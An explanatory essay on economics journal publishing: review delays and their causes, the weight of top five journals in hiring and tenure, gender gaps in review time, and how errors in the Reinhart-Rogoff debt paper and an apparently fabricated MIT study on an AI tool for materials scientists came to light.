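The most direct test gave at least weak evidence against the drift. If journals accept less polish in exchange for a better idea, papers with better ideas should need less revision. Ellison used later citations, and whether an editor put the paper near the front of an issue, as rough signs of a good idea. In every decade, papers with these signs got through review faster. If economists were putting less weight on ideas over time, this advantage should have shrunk between the 1970s and the 1990s, but in general it grew. Waits also got longer, so the advantage grew less as a share of the total wait. Citations and position in an issue may also have become better or worse signs of quality, so the result doesn't settle the question.

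The drift model could be tested better. Suppose a journal gives a fixed five-year term to an editor who demands many revisions. Under the drift model, economists would learn from those demands, and standards would stay higher after the editor left. If standards quickly returned to their old level, that would be evidence against the model. Researchers could also read referee reports to check whether people who had just received heavy demands as authors then made heavy demands as referees. Finding no connection would be stronger evidence against the model than anything in the data so far.

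Showing that economists judge their own papers accurately wouldn't be enough to refute Ellison's theory. He points out that anything else that keeps referees asking for slightly too much, such as a wish to impress the editor with a thorough report, would have the same effect.

### Where the two years go

The slowdown data end in 1999. For articles from 2012 and 2013, Hadavand and colleagues found that the time from submission to acceptance still averaged more than two years at four of the top five journals and the *Review of Economics and Statistics*. The average was just over one year at three leading journals in political science and psychology, and six months at *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

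Political science and psychology are a fairer comparison for economics than the natural sciences, where papers are shorter and journals have more space. Economics was still slower in 2020, when an economics article with a typical wait took longer than about 85 percent of articles in the other social science journals.

For the 241 articles they traced through three leading journals, the researchers also separated the time the journals took from the time the authors took. They sorted the articles by total time, split them into ten equal groups and compared the groups.

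| Articles | Months with the authors | Months with the journal |
|---|---|---|
| Middle tenth | 10 | 10 |
| Slowest tenth | 26 | 18 |

Authors had the paper for 16 of the 24 extra months that the slowest articles took. A quarter of all authors needed more than a year for their first revision.

Authors may have spent that time working or putting it off. Hadavand and colleagues lean towards procrastination as the explanation and argue that very few revisions need more than six months of actual work. This seems plausible for a theorist tidying a proof, but less so for someone negotiating access to a new dataset. The records contain only dates, so nobody can tell from them whether authors were working.

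There is some evidence that authors can revise faster if an editor asks. The *American Journal of Agricultural Economics* requests revisions within six months, and its median submit-accept time in 2020 was 10 months, compared with 12 to 19 at six leading specialised journals. The difference could be due to something else about agricultural economics. On the journals' side, one of the three journals in the study strictly limits referees to three months, and it spent nearly the same time on every paper.

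First decisions at the *American Economic Review* are now reasonably quick. The median was 77 days in 2020–21, with 84 percent of decisions within four months and 92 percent within six, according to minutes of the American Economic Association. According to Manusights, a commercial guide for authors, the editor's report for 2025 gives 77 percent within three months and 98 percent within six. But most first decisions are rejections, so these figures mainly show how soon authors can try another journal. Authors whose papers are eventually accepted still have to revise them. The *Econometrica* averages for 2023–24 add up to 24 months, only slightly less than in 1999.

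Waits have changed little since 1999, even though submissions kept rising until at least 2012. If competition for space were the main cause of the delays, journals should have become noticeably slower.

The American Economic Association has shown that a prestigious publisher can accept papers much faster, at least short ones. In 2019 it launched *American Economic Review: Insights*, which requires little or no revision. Hadavand and colleagues found that its articles from 2020 and 2021 took four months on average to be accepted, and that 90 percent took five months or less. The journal is small, with eight or nine papers in each quarterly issue (Gentzkow 2024, *Report of the Editor*).

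### Do more rounds make better papers?

A two-year wait might be justified if long reviews made papers much better. Hadavand and colleagues looked for a benefit in citations through 2020. Articles that went through a third round received more citations than those accepted after one resubmission, but a fourth round added little or nothing on average. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between journals, the estimates for the average article narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, though the estimate for the median article met it.

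Among articles with the same number of rounds, more time at the journal had no relation to citations after the same adjustment, and more time with the authors was associated with fewer citations. So an extra exchange between authors and referees may help, but there's no sign that a slower exchange does.

These are correlations, because nobody assigned papers to extra rounds at random. Editors may ask for a third round when they think a paper is especially important, in which case it would have attracted more citations anyway. They may also ask when a paper is in poor shape, in which case the comparison would understate how much the round helped. Slow authors may get fewer citations because they had lost interest in the project, or because the topic went out of date while they worked.

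Citations are also a poor measure of some of the goals of revision. They measure attention, and economists sometimes cite a paper to say it's wrong. Theory articles in the sample received about half as many citations as otherwise similar articles in other fields, but this doesn't mean they were half as good. A referee who catches a coding error before publication may save later researchers years of confusion without adding a single citation. In the q-r model, citations probably reflect q better than r, so a study based on them could easily miss much of what revisions achieve.

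Referees seem able to recognise papers that other economists will use. *What do Editors Maximize?* (Card and DellaVigna, 2017) studied decisions at four leading journals and found that papers with better referee recommendations later received more citations, and that editors largely followed the referees.

Papers by authors with long publication records were the one large exception. They later received more citations than other papers that referees had rated equally, and editors corrected for only part of this difference. In deciding which papers to send back for revision, editors discounted the citations of prolific authors by up to 80 percent. This would make sense if economists cite famous authors too much, so Card and DellaVigna asked specialists to compare matched pairs of papers and say how many citations each deserved. They found no sign that prolific authors receive too many, and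 conclude that referees and editors are trying to support less established authors. A journal that does this will publish some papers with fewer citations than the ones it rejected, and its editors may consider that worthwhile.

### The case for slow review

The best defence of the system starts from the fact that papers now circulate without it, so journals can take their time and concentrate on certification. They receive thousands of submissions and have room for only about 300 articles, so somebody has to choose, and referees seem to choose fairly well. The papers also improve during review. In 1990 the editors of the *Journal of Political Economy*, who had spent the previous decade deploring the delays, concluded that comments and time for reconsideration "usually lead to a significant improvement of an article".

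High standards can also improve papers before any referee sees them. Ellison, who is not enthusiastic about the system, noticed that even first drafts had become more thorough than published papers from the early 1970s. An economist who expects hard questions will run the checks in advance. Comparing articles that had more and fewer rounds of review wouldn't reveal this benefit, because all the authors expected the same scrutiny. One speaker in Munger's *Opportunity Cost of Rigor in Econ Publishing* goes further, arguing that modern empirical papers, though painful to read and write, produce better social science than many small studies with less careful designs.

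This is a good argument for having demanding referees, but a weaker one for taking two years. Journals do most of their selection at the first decision, which now usually takes a few months. Later rounds sometimes end in rejection, but they mainly improve papers that the editor already likes. That improvement has to be worth the authors' time. Many young economists told Ellison that they spent as much time revising old papers as working on new ones, and there is no data on the papers they would otherwise have written.

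Authors can't easily punish a journal for asking too much, either. In a study of page limits, Card and DellaVigna found that a top five journal has substantial monopoly power over submissions, while a journal ranked just below loses papers when it becomes less convenient. If authors will accept almost any demand from a top five journal, their continued submissions don't show that the demands are worthwhile. Card and DellaVigna also found that the *American Economic Review*'s limit made submissions about 5 percent shorter but had little or no effect on the length of the final manuscripts.

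The editors who defended slow review in 1990 also suggested testing their view by comparing initial submissions with the printed versions. Ellison proposed having people read both without knowing which was which. These readers could judge whether the later version was more convincing, and specialists could count the errors that referees had caught. Economics is well suited to this test because the working paper from around the time of submission often stays online. If the published versions were only slightly better, it would be hard to justify taking a year of an author's time to produce them.

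## Hiring and tenure: which tier counts, and when

An economist can get a first academic job without having published anything, but by the tenure decision about six years later the department wants to see journal acceptances, preferably from the top five.

### Getting hired on an unpublished paper

PhD students usually apply for jobs in the autumn of their sixth and last year. In *The Job Market*, slides for Notre Dame students, Sims (2024) lists what they send: a CV, a short cover letter, the job market paper, any other polished papers, evidence of teaching and typically three letters of recommendation from advisers. Sims thinks the letters are probably what gets a candidate an interview. After that, the outcome depends on the candidate and the paper.

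An interview lasts 30 to 45 minutes, and the interviewers always begin by asking the candidate to describe the job market paper. At many departments they discuss nothing else. The department then invites its favourite candidates to campus for half-hour meetings with individual professors and a 75- to 90-minute seminar, which Sims calls the most important part of the visit. The whole department attends, so candidates have to defend the paper to people outside its field as well as to specialists.

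Helppie McFall, Murray-Close and colleagues (2014), in *Is it all worth it?*, surveyed people who were on the job market between 2007 and 2010. On average, a candidate sent 107 applications and got about 17 interviews, six campus visits and three offers.

Before making an offer, a department spends a few months doing something like its own peer review. It can hardly wait for a journal, because if a student finishes a paper in the fifth year of a PhD and a top journal takes two years to accept it, the student will have left by then.

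This doesn't mean that departments judge the paper without regard to who wrote it. Cawley tells students that letters from senior professors carry more weight than letters from junior ones. Eberhardt, Facchini and Rueda (2026), in *Expanding Opportunities*, matched graduates of top PhD programmes to their advisers over 25 years and found that elite advisers still give their students a substantial advantage within academia. (More graduates now take jobs outside academia, where the top five presumably matter less.)

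### Do publications help before the first job?

Published articles seem to help job candidates, but most candidates don't have any. In the 2007–10 survey, 73 percent had none, 16 percent had one and 11 percent had two or more.

In *What is the profile of leading development economists on the PhD job market?*, the World Bank economist David McKenzie found much the same among stronger candidates. He looked at 46 candidates in development economics from 15 top US programmes, and 31 candidates whom the Bank's research group chose to interview. The typical candidate in both groups had two or three papers, no publications and no revise and resubmit. About a third had published something, and about a tenth had a revise and resubmit.

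Of the candidates the Bank interviewed, 29 percent had published, compared with 35 percent of the others. The groups are small and come from partly different fields, so the gap itself means little. But if a publication were close to a requirement, nearly all the interviewed candidates should have had one.

Larger studies do find that candidates with publications fare better. According to Marginal Revolution's *Is the economics job market worth it?* (2014), candidates in the 2007–10 survey with more publications received more offers. *Beauty, Brains and Connections*, which drew on the CVs of 1,010 candidates from 2011, found that high-quality publications were among the most important predictors of success. Some of this advantage probably exists because students who publish early also write better job market papers and get warmer letters, so a student can't infer from these results how much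 one more publication would help.

A revise and resubmit also helps a candidate, although these studies don't measure how much. Cawley calls it promising but a weaker signal than an acceptance. An accepted article counts as much as a published one, because both show that the candidate can finish a project and get it through peer review. A paper that is only under review doesn't count, since anyone can submit one.

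### Top five papers and tenure

The main evidence on tenure comes from Heckman and Moktan, who studied economists hired by the 35 leading US departments between 1996 and 2010. They circulated the study as an NBER working paper in October 2018, and the *Journal of Economic Literature* published it in 2020.

They compared economists who had similar numbers of articles in other journals but different numbers in the top five. According to UChicago News' *Study: Pressure to publish in top journals stifles creativity in economic research*, they estimated in the working paper that one top five article made an economist 90 percent more likely to receive tenure in a given year, two made it 260 percent more likely, and three 370 percent. Articles in other journals had much smaller effects.

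The percentages describe changes in a hazard rate, which here is the chance that an economist who doesn't yet have tenure gets it in a given year. An increase of 370 percent makes that chance 4.7 times as high. In the invented example below, an economist with no top five articles has a 5 percent chance of tenure each year, and the other rows apply the working paper's estimates to that figure.

| Top five articles | Chance of tenure in a given year | Chance of tenure within seven years |
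|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 30% |
| One | 9.5% | 50% |
| Two | 18% | 75% |
| Three | 23.5% | 85% |

So the economist with three articles has 4.7 times the yearly chance but is only 2.8 times as likely to have tenure after seven years. (The example is too simple in other ways. It gives people all their articles on day one and the same chance every year, whereas real tenure decisions bunch up towards the end of the clock.)

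A comparison of hazard rates can include economists who don't yet have a tenure decision. Someone who has been in a department for four years without a decision counts as four years without tenure, and the researchers don't have to guess the outcome. But the comparison doesn't separate getting tenure sooner from being more likely to get it at all. If one economist receives tenure in year four and another in year six, the first contributes to a higher rate even though both get tenure. Heckman and Moktan also estimated the overall chance of getting tenure in a first job, and top five articles greatly increased that as well, so speed isn't the whole explanation.

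### Would good economists get tenure anyway?

A hazard rate can't show that the articles caused tenure. Economists who publish in the top five may simply be better, and their colleagues, who attend their seminars and read their drafts, might have promoted them wherever the papers were published.

Some evidence supports this view. In *Ability and Employer Learning*, Oyer (2007) found that employers improve their estimates of an economist's ability early in the economist's career, and that what they learn affects where the economist ends up working. The advantage also starts before the first job, since *Alma mat(t)er(s)* found that the rank of an economist's PhD institution is an important predictor of publication in a top five journal. But Oyer's finding doesn't show how employers learn, and one obvious way is by looking at where people publish.

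In *The tyranny of the top five* (American Economic Association, 2020), Heckman and Moktan sorted economists into four groups by how often others had cited their work and compared people within each group. In all four groups, economists with more top five articles had a better chance of tenure. An economist in the least cited group with two top five articles had a better chance than one in the most cited group with none.

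They also surveyed assistant and associate professors hired by the top 50 US departments, who ranked top five publications as the most important of eight influences on tenure and promotion. They then asked the professors to imagine two candidates with the same number of articles of the same quality, one published in the top five and the other elsewhere. If only quality mattered, each candidate should have an even chance of being the one who gets tenure. Respondents from the top ten departments gave the candidate with top five articles an 89 percent chance on average, and those from lower-ranked departments gave slightly more.

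Neither answer is conclusive. Citations are a rough measure of ability, and a tenure committee may see things in a paper that citations don't reflect. The survey records the beliefs of mostly junior economists, who may not know what happens when the senior professors in their departments meet. A better test would compare economists whose papers an editor narrowly accepted with economists whose papers the same editor narrowly rejected, since the two groups should be about equally able. Differences in ability probably explain some of the effect, but they would have to be very large between equally cited economists to explain all of it.

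The belief that top five articles cause tenure affects how young economists spend their time, even if the belief is false. The American Economic Association's summary mentions economists without tenure who give up a good idea because a top five journal won't take it, or avoid large data projects that don't fit the format.

### How many good papers the top five miss

Departments that look for top five articles overlook a fair amount of influential work. Heckman and Moktan took all the articles that 25 leading economics journals published between 2000 and 2010 and ranked them by citations. Three journals outside the top five published 13.6 percent of the most cited 1 percent, and six others published a further 16 percent. Each of these nine journals had more of these articles than the *Review of Economic Studies*, which is in the top five.

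The top five can therefore have published at most about 70 percent of the most cited articles. That is still a large share for five journals out of 25, so a top five acceptance is some evidence in a paper's favor. But not having one isn't strong evidence against a candidate.

The typical article in the *Review of Economics and Statistics*, which is outside the top five, had fewer citations than most top five articles but more than the typical article in two of the five, the *Journal of Political Economy* and the *Review of Economic Studies*, combined. A committee that counts top five articles therefore gives it much less credit than a top five article with fewer citations.

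### The latest date to submit

The two-year wait matters much more for tenure than for hiring because the tenure clock has an end date. Suppose an economist starts a job in month 0 and the department decides on tenure in month 72, counting every paper accepted by then. One journal takes seven months to reject a paper, as in the minimum wage example, and a top five journal then takes another 24 months to accept it.

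The economist must submit to the accepting journal by month 48 (72 − 24) and to the rejecting one by month 41 (48 − 7), three years and five months into the job. The paper has to be finished by then, so a two-year project must start by month 17 (41 − 24).

The next table allows for more rejections. It also gives the chance that at least one of the journals accepts the paper, assuming each has a 6 percent chance of accepting it (the top five's average acceptance rate), independent of the others' decisions.

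| Earlier rejections | Latest first submission | Chance of at least one acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| None | Month 48 | 6% |
| One | Month 41 | 12% |
| Two | Month 34 | 17% |
| Three | Month 27 | 22% |
| Four | Month 20 | 27% |

An economist with time to try two journals per paper would need to submit six papers by month 41 to have a slightly better than even chance of one top five acceptance. An economist at a leading department should have better odds than the average author. But the journals' decisions aren't really independent, because a weakness that bothers one set of referees will probably bother the next.

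These dates may also allow too little time for delays. Hadavand and colleagues found that the slowest tenth of accepted articles took at least twice as long as the typical one. If the typical wait is 24 months, an economist who wants to allow for all but the slowest tenth needs 48. With one rejection, that moves the latest submission from month 41 to month 17. The longest wait in their sample was seven years and five months, which is longer than the tenure clock. If the department closes its file a year early so that outside experts have time to write their letters, every date in the table becomes another 12 months earlier.

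A revise and resubmit in month 72 is unlikely to win anyone tenure. Hadavand and colleagues report that, in their experience, committees heavily discount one, and they add that no risk-averse institution is likely to grant tenure on the strength of one. This is three economists' judgment, not a measurement, but it fits the incentives. A department that hires a new PhD on a promising paper can correct a mistake six years later, whereas tenure is permanent.

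The job market paper can therefore help an economist twice, first as a working paper when they apply for jobs and later as a journal article when they come up for tenure. It's already written in month 0, so there is time to submit it to all five top journals in turn and still have an acceptance by month 52.

### Fewer papers by year six

If journals slow down and tenure committees don't adjust, economists will have shorter CVs than equally productive predecessors. Conley, Crucini, Driskill and Onder tried to estimate how much shorter, and summarise the results in *Publication lags and young economists' research output* on VoxEU.

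In a simple model, an economist starts with three manuscripts, writes another each year, and submits every unpublished one to a journal that accepts 20 percent of submissions. If decisions take a year, each of the original three gets six tries in six years and has a 74 percent chance of acceptance (1 − 0.8⁶). If decisions take two years, each gets only three tries and the chance falls to 49 percent (1 − 0.8³). With the later manuscripts included, the expected number of accepted papers falls 43 percent, from 4.52 with one-year decisions to 2.58 with two-year decisions.

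The model probably overstates the damage, because its rejections take as long as its acceptances, while most real rejections still come within months. If rejections take one year and acceptances take two, the expected number is about 3.7, a fall of 19 percent instead of 43.

The researchers then looked at the publication records of 14,271 people who received economics PhDs in the US and Canada between 1986 and 2000. About half had published at least one article within six years, and the table covers only them. It counts articles in "AER equivalents", which give less credit for an article in a lesser journal than for one in the *American Economic Review*.

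| Rank among publishing graduates | 1986–88 graduates | 1998–2000 graduates |
|---|---|---|
| 99th percentile | 3.87 | 2.48 |
| 90th percentile | 1.34 | 0.73 |
| 80th percentile | 0.62 | 0.37 |

Even an economist who outperformed 90 percent of the later group had published less than one AER equivalent by the time of a typical tenure decision. Among graduates of the top 30 departments, the earliest group had published 68 percent more than the latest.

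When Conley and colleagues counted pages instead of articles, the decline was much weaker, and graduates of lower-ranked departments showed no decline. This suggests that part of the decline came from economists putting the same amount of work into fewer, longer articles. The researchers expect that tenure committees are more likely to count lines on a CV than pages, in which case the longer articles wouldn't help much at tenure time. They think a harder publishing environment is a more likely cause of the decline than weaker graduates, and advise departments to take that environment into account.

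### When another publication hurts

Economists whose papers are rejected by the top journals can usually publish them elsewhere. Powdthavee, Riyanto and Knetsch (2018) tested whether doing so helps an economist's reputation, in *Lower-rated publications do lower academics' judgments of publication lists*.

VoxEU's *Economists' publications lists: Less may be better* gives the average ratings from a survey that asked economists at 44 universities to score an imaginary colleague's publication list from 1 to 10. Some saw a short list that included two articles in top five journals. Others saw the same list with articles in lower-ranked journals added. Another pair of lists replaced the top five articles with ones in two middle-ranking journals.

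| Best journals on the list | Short list | Same list plus lower-ranked articles |
|---|---|---|
| Two in the top five | 8.1 | 7.6 |
| None in the top five | 7.0 | 6.3 |

The longer lists contained strictly more research but got lower ratings. Raters seem to have judged the average quality of a list instead of the total. Other respondents, who saw the short and long lists side by side, did not rate the longer one lower.

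Only 16 percent of the people invited took part, and they rated a list with no other information. A real committee has letters, the papers themselves and usually other candidates to compare, so its situation may be closer to the side-by-side version. But a dean skimming one CV, or a letter writer forming a first impression, is in about the same position as the people who saw a single list.

If economists expect this penalty, some will leave a paper as a working paper after the better journals reject it. That could explain a few of the working papers that never reach a journal. Readers can still find these papers, but they don't know that the authors kept them out of weaker journals to protect their CVs.

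### Longer review for women

Some authors wait longer than others. *Gender and the time cost of peer review* (Alexander, Gorelkina and colleagues, 2021) covers 2,359 articles that the journal *Energy Economics* accepted, 343 of them with a woman as corresponding author (the author who deals with the journal). It adjusts for the quality of the papers, mainly using later citations.

In each round, referees took four to ten days longer over the women's papers, and the authors took 11 to 31 days longer to revise them. The women's papers also went through slightly more rounds, and altogether took one to two months longer. At 32 other economics and finance journals, the gap was 18 to 29 days. Over ten papers, these gaps add up to six to 20 extra months under review.

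The gap may be larger at the top journals. Alexander and colleagues cite Hengel (2022), which found that women's papers spent three to six months longer under review at two leading general journals. In the example above, this delay would move the latest date for a first submission from month 41 to between months 35 and 38, even if the rejecting journal was no slower.

The part of the gap that comes from authors' revisions is the hardest to interpret. Women may receive tougher reports, or they may have less time to revise because of childcare or heavier teaching. The data cover only accepted papers, so the researchers can't add up the time men and women lose to rejections. But the gaps shrank, and eventually disappeared, as individual referees reviewed more papers. Differences in childcare wouldn't explain that pattern, and editors could fairly easily try sending more of women's papers to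 experienced referees.

### Reading the papers instead

Departments could, in principle, rely less on a handful of journals. Robert Shimer, then chair of Chicago's economics department, told The Chicago Maroon, the university's student newspaper, that many departments, especially outside the top ones, grade tenure candidates with a numeric formula that favours top five articles. He thought an excellent department shouldn't rely heavily on those articles.

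In Equitable Growth's *How to Fix the Curse of the Five*, Roger Farmer describes a department that planned to let a junior colleague's tenure depend on whether the *American Economic Review* accepted one paper. A friend of Farmer's asked why the department would delegate its decision to the journal's editor. Farmer proposes giving more than five journals equal weight and judging candidates on their best three articles. Counting only the best three would remove any reason to hide a paper in a lower-ranked journal.

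Heckman and Moktan doubt that a longer list of approved journals would be enough. They want departments to read candidates' work closely, including unpublished working papers, and judge it for themselves. Departments already do this when they hire, but only for a few finalists with one main paper each. A tenure candidate may have ten papers, and the department also has to convince university administrators outside economics, who can't easily judge any of them.

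## Two influential papers whose faults were found after they had circulated

Even leading economists can struggle to judge a paper before a journal has reviewed it. A 2010 paper on government debt influenced budget debates for three years before a graduate student found mistakes in its most striking statistic. A 2024 paper on AI impressed a Nobel laureate, but six months after the paper appeared online, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data.

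### Reinhart and Rogoff's 90 percent threshold

In January 2010 Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff released *Growth in a Time of Debt*, an NBER working paper on whether economies grow more slowly when their governments are deep in debt. For their main comparison they took 20 advanced economies from 1946 to 2009 and sorted each country's years into four groups by the ratio of public debt to GDP. They reported no obvious link between debt and growth until debt passed 90 percent of GDP. Above that level, median growth was about one percentage point lower and average growth almost four points lower. The average in the top group was −0.1 percent a year, so heavily indebted economies seemed to be shrinking.

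The authors described the findings in the *Financial Times* before the end of January, and the NBER's summary, also titled *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), followed in April. In May the paper appeared in the *American Economic Review*'s annual Papers and Proceedings issue, which prints short papers from the American Economic Association's conference. The association's incoming president chooses those papers with a committee. The issue's editor, William Johnson, told reporters that they don't go through normal peer review, according to Business Insider's *JOURNAL EDITOR* (2013). The NBER had included a notice that nobody had reviewed the working paper, but many people who saw the journal's name on the later version probably assumed that referees had reviewed it.

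Politicians used the paper heavily. Paul Ryan's budget plan, which the US House of Representatives passed, cited it as its only evidence on how high debt affects growth and called that evidence "conclusive". George Osborne, then the UK's finance minister, and Olli Rehn of the European Commission also cited the authors' work. The article reported only an association between high debt and lower growth.

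### Three problems in one average

Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, repeatedly tried and failed to reproduce the results. One of his professors, Robert Pollin, at first assumed Herndon was wrong and took about a month to be convinced, according to the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013). Reinhart and Rogoff had posted their country data online, but the files didn't show which series and years they had used in the paper. On 4 April 2013 they sent Herndon and his professors the working spreadsheet. Eleven days later, Herndon, Pollin and Michael Ash posted their own working paper.

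The journal version, by Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, traces the −0.1 percent to three main problems:

- **A spreadsheet error.** A formula that should have averaged rows 30 to 49 stopped at row 44. It left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. Austria and Denmark never had debt above 90 percent in this period, but Belgium had it for 25 years, longer than any other country.
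- **Missing years.** The calculation left out the years just after the Second World War for Australia, Canada and New Zealand. New Zealand's debt was above 90 percent in five years, and its economy grew by 7.7, 11.9, −9.9, 10.8 and −7.6 percent in them. Only the last of these, 1951, stayed in.
- **Equal weights for countries.** Reinhart and Rogoff averaged each country's high-debt years and then took the average across countries. New Zealand's one year therefore counted as much as the UK's 19.

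Someone had also copied New Zealand's −7.6 into the summary sheet as −7.9.

| Country | Years with debt above 90% | Average growth as first calculated | Average growth with all years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 5 | left out | 3.8% |
| Belgium | 25 | left out | 2.6% |
| Canada | 5 | left out | 3.0% |
| Greece | 19 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Ireland | 7 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Italy | 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Japan | 11 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
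| New Zealand | 5 | −7.9% (1951 only) | 2.6% |
| United Kingdom | 19 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| United States | 4 | −2.0% | −2.0% |
| **All countries** | 110 | **−0.1%** (countries count equally) | **2.2%** (years count equally) |

The seven figures in the first growth column add up to −0.5, an average of −0.1 percent. Without New Zealand, a small country whose figure came from one bad year, the average would have been 1.2 percent.

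The spreadsheet error became famous, but it distorted the average less than the other two problems did together. Herndon and colleagues recalculated the average with each combination of the three problems.

| Problems left in the calculation | Average growth above 90% |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| Any one of the three | 1.9% |
| Spreadsheet error and missing years | 1.7% |
| Spreadsheet error and equal weights | 1.4% |
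| Missing years and equal weights | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.0% |
| All three and the copying mistake | −0.1% |

Weighting countries equally is defensible on its own. A country's growth in one year tends to resemble its growth in the next, so 19 British years don't contain 19 times as much information as one year from New Zealand. Herndon and colleagues concede that this might justify something other than counting every year equally, but object that Reinhart and Rogoff never made the argument. Equal weighting became dangerous when the missing years left New Zealand with only one observation, from a terrible year.

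### The authors' reply

Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the spreadsheet error the night they received the critique. In *Reinhart and Rogoff: Responding to Our Critics* (2013), they denied choosing data to suit their conclusion. They pointed out that they had also left out Spain in the 1960s because their sources disagreed. Spain had low debt and fast growth then, so including it would have strengthened their result. This is a fair point against the charge of deliberate cherry-picking. Herndon and colleagues answer that Reinhart and Rogoff never explained why they kept the US figures for 1946 to 1949, when the economy mostly shrank, but dropped the same years for three other countries.

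Reinhart and Rogoff also said that they had always stressed medians, which one extreme year can't distort so easily. Their formal correction, *Errata* (Reinhart and Rogoff, 2013), puts average growth for countries with debt above 90 percent of GDP at 1.0 or 2.0 percent, depending on which historical series they use for New Zealand. The median is 1.9 or 2.5 percent, compared with 2.9 percent for countries with debt between 60 and 90 percent of GDP. The drop in the median is therefore 1.0 or 0.4 percentage points, compared with 1.3 in the original paper.

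Their best defence was a longer article they had published with Vincent Reinhart in 2012, which put average growth at high debt at 2.3 percent, almost the same as their critics' figure. But this meant they had published an estimate far from the 2010 article's −0.1 percent months before Herndon got the spreadsheet. Nobody had corrected the 2010 article, and people went on citing it.

Both sides therefore found somewhat slower growth at high debt. They disagreed more about whether growth drops sharply at 90 percent. When Herndon and colleagues split the top group, average growth was 2.4 percent for debt between 90 and 120 percent of GDP and 1.6 percent above that, which looks more like a gradual decline than a sudden drop. Neither calculation shows that debt causes slow growth, since a recession also raises the ratio of debt to GDP. Rogoff remained unpersuaded, and in *FAQ on Herndon, Ash and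 Pollin's Critique* (October 2013) he accused the three of misrepresentation and selective omission.

### Would referees have caught it?

Referees might well have caught the problem with New Zealand. They would probably have asked how the authors knew that debt slowed growth, and they might have wanted a table of each country's postwar growth, where New Zealand's −7.9 percent would have stood out. There were also smaller warning signs in print. The article's text gives 1,186 observations but the note under its chart gives 1,180, and the averages in the chart didn't quite match those in the working paper's appendix.

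Referees would probably have missed the spreadsheet error. Johnson told Business Insider that an internal data error is very hard to detect unless somebody tries to replicate the work, which referees aren't necessarily expected to do. *When Economists Make Mistakes* (Romero 2014) makes the same point about peer review in general. Liran Einav, then a coeditor of *Econometrica*, told Romero that an editor's role "is not to be the police".

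The critique appeared 39 months after the working paper, but only 11 days after the critics got the spreadsheet. If the spreadsheet had been posted in January 2010, another economist could have found all three problems before the conference issue came out, though someone would still have had to check it. The journal version of the critique appeared online in December 2013, eight months after its working paper version had set off a worldwide argument.

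### An AI experiment that impressed everyone

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a second-year PhD student at MIT, posted a paper on arXiv about a large US company that had given an AI tool to 1,018 materials scientists. The tool suggested recipes for new compounds, and the scientists decided which to test. The company supposedly gave the tool to randomly chosen teams in three waves, which would have made this a rare real-world experiment on whether AI speeds up research.

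In *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, Toner-Rodgers (2024) reported that scientists with an AI tool discovered 44 percent more materials, and that patent filings rose by 39 percent and product prototypes by 17 percent. According to the paper, output rose by 81 percent for the top tenth of scientists, while the bottom third gained little, and 82 percent of the scientists were less satisfied with their work.

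Experts had seen the work before it went online. Toner-Rodgers had presented it at an MIT lunch seminar in June, and the audience at an NBER seminar received it well in November. Daron Acemoglu, who had just won the Nobel prize, called it "fantastic", and the labour economist David Autor was "floored". A witness cited the paper in congressional testimony in November, *Nature* highlighted it, and the *Wall Street Journal* profiled its author in December. According to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*, the European Central Bank and the Congressional Research Service also referred to it. Toner-Rodgers had submitted the paper to the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, but no journal had accepted it.

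The doubts came from Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who thought the technology sounded too good for the date when the company had supposedly adopted it. He knew of only two US materials companies with so many scientists, Corning and 3M, and wondered why either would keep such a success secret. Dugan and Lahart report in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* (*Wall Street Journal*, 2025) that he emailed Acemoglu and Autor on 5 January 2025. The two professors looked into it and took the case to MIT's disciplinary committee in February.

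The public did not learn of this for months. In March Toner-Rodgers presented the paper at a workshop on AI and materials science. On 30 April Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts to Ask the Questions?* (2025) still reported the 44, 39 and 17 percent figures as findings.

On 16 May, MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Acemoglu and Autor added that nobody should rely on the findings. MIT understood that only an author could request a withdrawal from arXiv, and it had told Toner-Rodgers to do so. When he didn't, MIT asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn, and arXiv removed it. arXiv cited concerns about the data and incomplete ethics-board requirements, according to an editor's note on *The Scientist vs. the Machine* (2025), an Atlantic podcast episode about the paper.

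The full story isn't public because MIT, citing student privacy, hasn't published its review. According to Dugan and Lahart, Toner-Rodgers told other students that the data came from a real company and that he had faked only the agreement to use them. Corning and 3M said they hadn't run the experiment or given him data. The two reporters conclude that he appears to have invented the whole study.

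### Would the journal have caught this one?

*AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!* (2025), by a writer with a background in materials science, argues that Toner-Rodgers's paper would probably have passed peer review if it hadn't attracted so much attention. Many of the warning signs were in the science. The paper applied a single measure of novelty to metals, polymers and other very different materials, and it judged a material's quality only by how close it came to a few target properties. A materials scientist might have objected at once, but an economics journal would normally send the paper to economists. The same article reports that Toner-Rodgers's website listed a revise and resubmit from the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, though the journal doesn't appear to have confirmed this.

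Economists had some clues of their own. In one appendix table, estimates more than ten standard errors from zero had stars for too weak a level of significance. Drafts from April and September 2024 also differed on basic facts. The number of research teams fell from 421 in the first draft to 221 in the second, and AI's share of idea generation fell from more than three-quarters to 57 percent. A referee would normally see only the submitted version, but people who read both drafts could have asked why the second had 200 fewer teams.

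The editor might have exposed the problem by insisting on seeing the data. But journals often make exceptions for confidential company data, and a good forgery would pass a test that only reran the code, so someone would have had to contact the company to detect it.

Elkan raised his doubts within two months of the paper appearing on arXiv, which is extremely fast by the standards of economics journals. The public learned of them more than four months later. Some of that delay protected a student from being publicly accused before anyone had investigated, but other researchers kept using the results in the meantime.

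### What review and data checks usually catch

Two famous failures can't show how well journals check ordinary papers. *Unpacking P-Hacking and Publication Bias* (Brodeur, Carrell, Figlio and Lusher, 2023) examined submissions to the *Journal of Human Resources*, including rejected ones, for results that bunch just past the usual threshold for statistical significance. Bunching suggests either that authors tried different analyses until one gave a significant result (p-hacking), or that journals prefer significant results.

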